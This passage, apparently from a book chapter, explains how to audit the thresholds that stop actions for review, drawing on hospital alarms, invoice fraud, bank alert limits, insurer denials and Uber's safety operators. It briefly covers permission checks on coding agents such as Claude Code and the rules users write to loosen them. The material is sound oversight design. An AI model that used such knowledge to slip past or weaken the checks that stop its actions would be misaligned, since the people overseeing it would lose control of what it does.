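Reducing the number of stops can make people safer if it lets them attend to the stops that matter. Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital* describes how Boston Medical Center tested this on one ward. The hospital removed heart-rate alarms that reset themselves and required nurses to view and act on each remaining alarm. Audible alarms fell from 87,823 a week to 9,967. PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise* reports that staff responded more to the remaining alarms and agreed that care was safer. However, the pilot lasted only six weeks, and staff opinion is weaker evidence than patients' outcomes.

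*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that a newborn intensive care unit cut one type of oxygen alarm by 64%. The unit tracked a safety measure chosen beforehand and found no harm to patients. But fewer alarms don't always restore attention. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) found that new default settings and a standard training session did not reduce alarm fatigue in another unit.

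An improvement and a harmful loosening can look the same to the people whose workload they reduce. Suppose the invoice firm is considering two changes to escalate fewer invoices. The figures for the $20,000 cap are invented, and the others come from the first chapter.

| Rule | Invoices stopped a month | Forgeries caught | Forgeries missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present cap of $10,000 | 50 | 2 | 3 |
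| Cap of $20,000 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Hold invoices with changed bank details | 20 | 4 | 1 |

Both changes cut the clerk's work by 60% and raise the share of stops that turn out to be forgeries, from 4% to 5% with the higher cap and to 20% with the bank-details check. The threshold may therefore have been loosened even if that share rises. The firm can tell which change is an improvement only by looking for missed forgeries and counting them. Before making a change, it should write down how many forgeries it expects to miss, and then check the prediction.

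### Start with the records

An audit should begin with the recorded reason for the current threshold. A good record includes the estimated loss, the cost of a stop, the reviewers' catch rate and the date of each estimate. If the reason is the number of available staff, the firm has set its threshold for throughput. U.S. Bank's minutes gave no reason for its caps on the six rules. The auditor should also ask how the firm chose the number, because the scores that replaced the bank's quota looked like a risk threshold but reproduced the old limit.

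The auditor should next plot the monthly stop rate alongside the workload and the number of incidents. If the firm's invoices double from 1,000 to 2,000 a month while stops stay at 50, the stop rate has halved. A new customer with many small orders may explain the change, but when the number of stops stays flat as the workload rises, it often means that staffing determines the threshold. The auditor should plot each incident in the month it happened, not the month somebody discovered it. Recent months will still look safer than they were, because some of their incidents won't have been discovered yet.

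A single stop rate is weak evidence of whether a check works. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May included a blocked action. The company told Vorwerck this was evidence that the check was working. The rate shows that the check was active, but not how many harmful actions it missed.

Overall figures can also hide a change in one category. At the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, reviewers decide in advance whether to pay for treatment, and the harm to look for is a wrongful denial. According to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the company denied 7.3% of requests in 2019 and 7.6% in 2022, while the denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7%.

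The increase doesn't prove that the extra denials were wrong. In 2021, a company committee tentatively approved an automated model after hearing that tests had produced "faster handle times" and more denials. According to the committee's minutes, the extra denials came from evidence that earlier reviews had missed. An auditor would want to check a sample of those cases. In a July letter to the company, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) noted that large insurers claim to be reducing the burden of advance approval. Checking that claim would require the same breakdown by type of care.

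### Sample below the threshold

The auditor needs to review a random sample of actions that did not trigger a stop (below-threshold sampling), because harm that nobody noticed won't appear in the records.

If a share p of those actions is harmful, the chance that n random samples contain no harmful action is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n clean samples, we can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below about 3/n. Confirming that it is below a threshold of 0.056%, or one in 1,800, takes 3 × 1,800 = 5,400 clean samples. At $5 each, they would cost the invoice firm $27,000. The firm has only 950 unstopped invoices a month, so it would have to check every one for nearly six months.

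A firm may fail this test even if its true rate is below 0.056%. If the rate were half that, a sample of 5,400 payments would contain no harmful ones only about 22% of the time. If the sample contained one harmful payment, the firm would need to sample about 8,500 payments to support the same claim. The rule also assumes that the person checking the sample spots every harmful payment. If that person catches only 90% of them, the firm needs a sample of 6,000 instead of 5,400.

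Showing that a threshold is much too loose takes far fewer samples. Each month, three of the firm's 950 unstopped invoices are forged, so a random sample of 1,000 drawn over a year would have about a 96% chance of including at least one forgery. At U.S. Bank, where 38% of the accounts sampled below the limits looked suspicious, a sample of ten would have had a 99% chance of including at least one such account.

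When 5,400 samples are too many, the auditor can check the payments most likely to cause harm. For the invoice firm, these are payments just under the cap, payments to new suppliers, payments with changed bank details, and groups of payments to one supplier that together exceed the cap. Checking every invoice with changed bank details would cost $100 a month and find most of the forgeries. The auditor should also check payments that would have triggered a stop under the previous threshold. If the firm had raised its cap from $10,000 to $12,000, the auditor would check the invoices between those amounts to see what the change had let through.

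Targeted sampling can show that a threshold is too loose, but not that it is strict enough. Its results also don't apply to everything below the threshold. For example, U.S. Bank's wider re-examination produced 2,121 reports from more than 24,000 new alerts, or about 9%, far below the 38% the consultant found. A sensible firm would put most of its effort into targeted samples but keep a small random sample for dangers nobody has thought of.

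Under the plan suggested in the chapter on medical devices, the firm would raise its cap after 500 payments without a forgery. By the same arithmetic, those payments would show only that the risk is below about 0.6%, which is more than ten times the break-even level. The firm would need more evidence, such as an effective check on changed bank details. It could also pool samples with other firms. If 200 similar firms with the same threshold each checked 27 payments, they would have 5,400 between them, at a cost of $135 per firm.

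### Test the reviewers and trace each approval

A stop protects nobody if the reviewer approves everything. The auditor can measure how often the reviewer catches bad cases by planting some with a known answer, as Anthropic did in its trial. At the invoice firm, the auditor would send the clerk realistic forgeries and make sure the bank can't pay any that the clerk approves. Some should arrive after a long run of honest invoices, when the clerk is likely to be least attentive.

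The time spent on each review is a warning sign that is easier to check. ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm picked out the claims, and former employees said that doctors signed off the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals would have revealed few of its mistakes.

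Evidence about reviewers helps only if someone looks at it. Uber filmed its operators, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. But it rarely checked the footage, and the NTSB found no sign that it had reviewed any recordings of the Tempe operator before the crash.

The last step is to list every loosening, with who asked for it, who approved it and what each stood to gain. The list should include changes that leave the numerical threshold the same, such as a longer delay, a new exception, fewer reviewers or Uber's move from two operators to one.

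A signed validation does not prove that anyone independently checked the system. The US banking regulator, the OCC, had recommended that U.S. Bank get an independent check of its monitoring software. The software's manager wrote the validation himself and had a colleague sign it, assuring the colleague that he wasn't "making any representation" that he was validating anything. The chief compliance officer also removed the alert limits from a presentation meant for the chief executive. An auditor should therefore talk to the people who run the system and personally repeat at least one test.

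### Rules for changing a threshold

Anyone who works with an agent should be able to tighten its threshold, but only someone who gains nothing from throughput should be able to approve loosening it. Uber adopted part of this after the crash by letting any employee ask for a halt to testing on safety grounds and making its safety team independent of the developers. The NTSB judged that Uber's planned safety system and closer oversight of operators had begun to address the company's failings, but nobody has measured the effect of each change.

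Where a needless stop can hurt someone, as with an insulin pump, a tightened threshold should expire quickly unless a clinician confirms it. A firm should also treat any decision to end sampling of cases below the threshold as loosening the threshold. U.S. Bank kept some of its caps for about two years after it ended such tests.

The threshold's owner should not receive a bonus for output. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared cases. An investigation republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, reports that Cigna's dashboards allowed four minutes for a typical advance approval and that doctors complained they couldn't do the work properly in that time. This is evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show how many decisions changed as a result. Removing the bonus won't help an owner who can't pay for reviewers. FinCEN considers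 appointing a compliance officer insufficient if that person lacks authority, resources or time.

Software should automatically log every change to a threshold, with the old level, the new level and who made the change. U.S. Bank's false minutes show why a written explanation can't replace such a log. For coding agents, the log should include the permission rules that users write for themselves. A firm can also fix one default for everyone, as the healthcare technology company Garner Health did for its 550 employees.

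Incident reports should not have to go through the threshold's owner. When U.S. Bank's new compliance officer emailed concerns about unmonitored money transfers, the chief compliance officer dismissed them and reprimanded him for putting them in writing. FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations after subordinates had warned him about the alert limits. Such a penalty gives managers a reason to act on written warnings, but also to discourage staff from writing them. A firm should therefore send each report automatically to someone outside the owner's department, such as the outside accountant in the invoice firm's case.
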